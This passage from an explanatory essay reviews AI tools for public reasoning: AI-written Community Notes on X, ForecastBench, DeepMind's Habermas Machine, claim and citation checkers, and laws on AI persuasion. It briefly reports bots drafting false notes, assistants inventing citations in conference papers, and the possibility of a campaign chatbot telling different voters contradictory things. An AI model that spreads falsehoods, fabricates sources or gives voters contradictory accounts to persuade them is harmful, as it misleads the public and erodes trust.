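The most worrying result is that volunteers on the political right rated AI notes barely higher than human notes. Li and Bakker scored each rating from 0 for unhelpful to 1 for helpful, and used volunteers' past ratings to place them on the left, on the right or in between. AI notes scored 0.098 higher than human notes among neutral volunteers, 0.095 higher among those on the left, and only 0.012 higher among those on the right. Li and Bakker summarise this as more positive ratings across the political spectrum, which is accurate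 on average but leaves out how small the advantage was on the right. The result may be due as much to the fact-checking sites that bots tend to cite as to the wording of the notes. It also comes from one bot, which Li and Bakker built themselves.

Volunteers catch many of the bots' mistakes. One bot wrote a note saying that Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021, and volunteers kept it from appearing. But even a rejected draft can do harm. In October 2025 a bot proposed a note that wrongly dated a video of a Boston protest to 2017. X never showed the note to the public, but a screenshot of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted.

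Accurate notes can also appear late or not at all. DiResta, who studies election rumours, built a bot for the 2026 midterm elections. State and local government websites often block automated visitors, so the bot has to wait for a journalist to report what officials have already published. When influencers claimed that officials were rigging a vote count against Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, both people and bots proposed corrections, but none got enough support from both sides to appear. Adding more writers can't fix that lack of agreement. Elon Musk, who owns X, had helped spread the claim, which is one reason it matters that X now writes half of the visible notes. X has published the Community Writer's code and prompts, so outsiders can at least inspect how it chooses posts.

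Other organisations are copying the idea independently of the agendas. *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, from the journalism institute Poynter, lets anyone follow the institute's own note-writing bot as it works. The larger proposal, to put notes on any website, still hasn't got past prototypes such as Henry Stanley's browser extension, which he began before Forethought announced its sketches.

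### AI forecasting

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which regularly generates new questions and compares AI systems with members of the public and with superforecasters. In October 2025 the institute reported average Brier scores, adjusted for difficulty, of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, where lower is better. Forecasters would get about the same scores by always giving 72% and 68%, respectively, to whatever ends up happening. The institute projected that models would close the gap in late 2026, with a margin of error of about a year.

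The projection appears to have been about right, since Alexander found that the best specialised systems were at least as good as top humans by November 2026. Earlier tournaments on Metaculus had produced similar results. In the summer of 2025, a system from the startup Mantic came eighth in a contest with several hundred entrants, most of them human.

ForecastBench also depends on automatic question writing, one of Finnveden's proposals. Its researchers began work around the time of his lists, so he probably didn't give them the idea. But Coefficient Giving funded the institute, and without that funding the benchmark might have come later, since few customers would pay for it.

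AI forecasters would probably have appeared almost as soon without the agendas, because general models were improving anyway and traders will pay for accurate forecasts.

Evidence that decision-makers use the forecasts is much weaker. Startups have paying customers, but the Forecasting Research Institute's examples are largely confidential, and no government or AI company appears to have publicly named a decision that an AI forecast changed. Coefficient Giving had warned that a record of accuracy often isn't enough to convince decision-makers, so it wanted tools that explain a forecast's reasoning. AI forecasts have now largely reached the accuracy that the agendas asked for, and how much decision-makers use them will show whether accuracy was the main obstacle.

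### AI mediation

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to help groups find statements they can agree on. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues published the results in *Science* in October 2024. Altogether, 5,734 people in the UK took part, mostly in groups of about five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age. Each discussion went like this:

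1. Each person privately writes an opinion.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts. Software combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes, and selects the best drafts.
4. The group ranks those drafts, and each person criticises the winner.
5. The models use the criticisms to produce revised statements, and the group votes again.

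In one experiment, a person in each group also wrote statements for the group and earned a financial reward for doing it well. The others preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. This margin is modest, and the human writers weren't trained mediators, so the result is only weak evidence of how the AI would compare with a professional. The AI statements tended to include minority views, and people's opinions moved closer together after the discussion. The researchers got similar results with a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population.

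The machine doesn't check facts, so a group could agree on something false. The participants also had nothing at stake. People in a real dispute may hide what they want, as the buyer and seller of the boat did. And a statement that everybody endorses doesn't commit anyone to do anything.

DeepMind released the code for the Habermas Machine, but no public body is known to have used it to reach a decision. The best-known public exercise since then was an online consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in early 2025, in which almost 8,000 people took part. Google's Jigsaw unit helped summarise the results with AI, which is an easier task than mediation and closer to what Talk to the City does.

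A similar process did reach a large platform in February 2026, when X introduced Collaborative Notes. An experienced volunteer asks for a note, Grok drafts it, other volunteers rate and criticise the draft, and Grok revises it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examines 19,146 drafts on 10,600 posts. Feedback made the notes more helpful, especially when someone challenged the draft's main claim and Grok accepted the criticism. But these notes appeared less often than notes written by people alone or by AI alone, largely because too few volunteers took part. Responding to a draft is optional on X, whereas the Habermas Machine's participants were recruited for an experiment and had to respond.

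Bakker connects the two projects, since he also worked on the 2025 paper about language models in Community Notes and the field test with Li. DeepMind's research predates most of the published designs for AI mediators, including Forethought's, so it can't be credited to the agendas.

### Citation and claim checking

Most people who want AI to check a claim ask a general assistant rather than a dedicated checker. Between March and September 2025, people on X made more than a million such requests to Grok and Perplexity, according to Indicator. In the three months after Grok's launch, Community Notes requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell. Thomas Renault and colleagues, who also noticed the fall in notes, suggest that people may be using chatbots as a substitute, though they can't show that Grok caused the fall.

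Asking a chatbot is faster, but volunteers don't vote on its answer. In Renault and colleagues' data, Grok and Perplexity agreed on only about half of the posts that both had assessed. X has since connected Grok to its notes system. A reply asking Grok whether something is true now helps bring the post to the attention of AI note writers, so one person's question can lead to a correction that everyone sees.

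Dedicated source checking now exists mainly as a step inside other products. Young's bot used a separate model call to compare a note with its source. X's Community Writer has a stricter check for pictures and videos, in which a model compares screenshots of the post and the source. If a note says that a photo is from an earlier event, the source must contain exactly the same photo. A note that fails the first check must pass three more in a row. These checks resemble the citation checker that Forethought suggested as a first product, but readers never see them run.

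Some specialist products do exist. GPTZero, a company best known for detecting AI-written text, announced in January 2026 that its checker had found 100 invented citations in 51 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. General assistants presumably produced many of these citations. Forethought's main concern was whether a paper supports the sentence that cites it, which is much harder to check than whether the paper exists. The 2025 hackathon team tried its prototype, which looks for serious errors, on about 100 papers.

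Few public comparisons test dedicated checkers and assistants on the same claims. Elicit's own test against web search services covers finding evidence, not judging it. A dedicated checker's advantage is probably that it runs the same check every time, whereas an assistant may skip it unless the user asks. But users already have an assistant open, and so far that seems to matter more. Companies had plenty of commercial reason to add search and citations to assistants even without a published agenda.

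### The remaining proposals

**Track records of sources.** Forethought mentions early prototypes of software that rates public figures, but none seems to have become a widely used product. X uses similar records internally. The Community Writer predicts whether a post deserves a note partly from how many notes the author's earlier posts received and how volunteers rated those notes. X also scores people who request notes by how their past requests turned out. X doesn't display either record as a warning beside anyone's name, which avoids most of the legal trouble but also means that a bad record causes no public embarrassment.

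**Negotiation software.** Walmart began testing a bot from the company Pactum in 2021, years before Forethought's paper. The bot negotiated payment terms and discounts by chat with suppliers too small to justify a human buyer's time, and reached agreement with 64% of those in the pilot. It works only for Walmart, so it is a version of Forethought's AI delegate without the neutral mediator. Ordinary purchasing created enough demand for a delegate, but nobody has yet shown similar demand for a mediator that rival governments would trust with their secrets.

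**An AI advice agency in government.** No government is known to have created the independent agency that Finnveden proposed. Britain's Incubator for AI, a team inside a government department, builds tools for civil servants, including one that sorts responses to public consultations. It answers to ministers, so it can't give Parliament the kind of independent analysis that the Congressional Budget Office gives Congress.

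**Law on AI persuasion.** Since 2019, California has prohibited people from using a bot that pretends to be human to influence a vote or a sale. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that seriously distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. Negotiators agreed on the act in December 2023, a month before Finnveden's list, and the ban took effect in February 2025. Neither law requires a campaign's chatbot to take the same positions with every voter or to cite a source for each claim. A chatbot that admits to being a machine could still give voters contradictory accounts of whether a candidate will raise the minimum wage.
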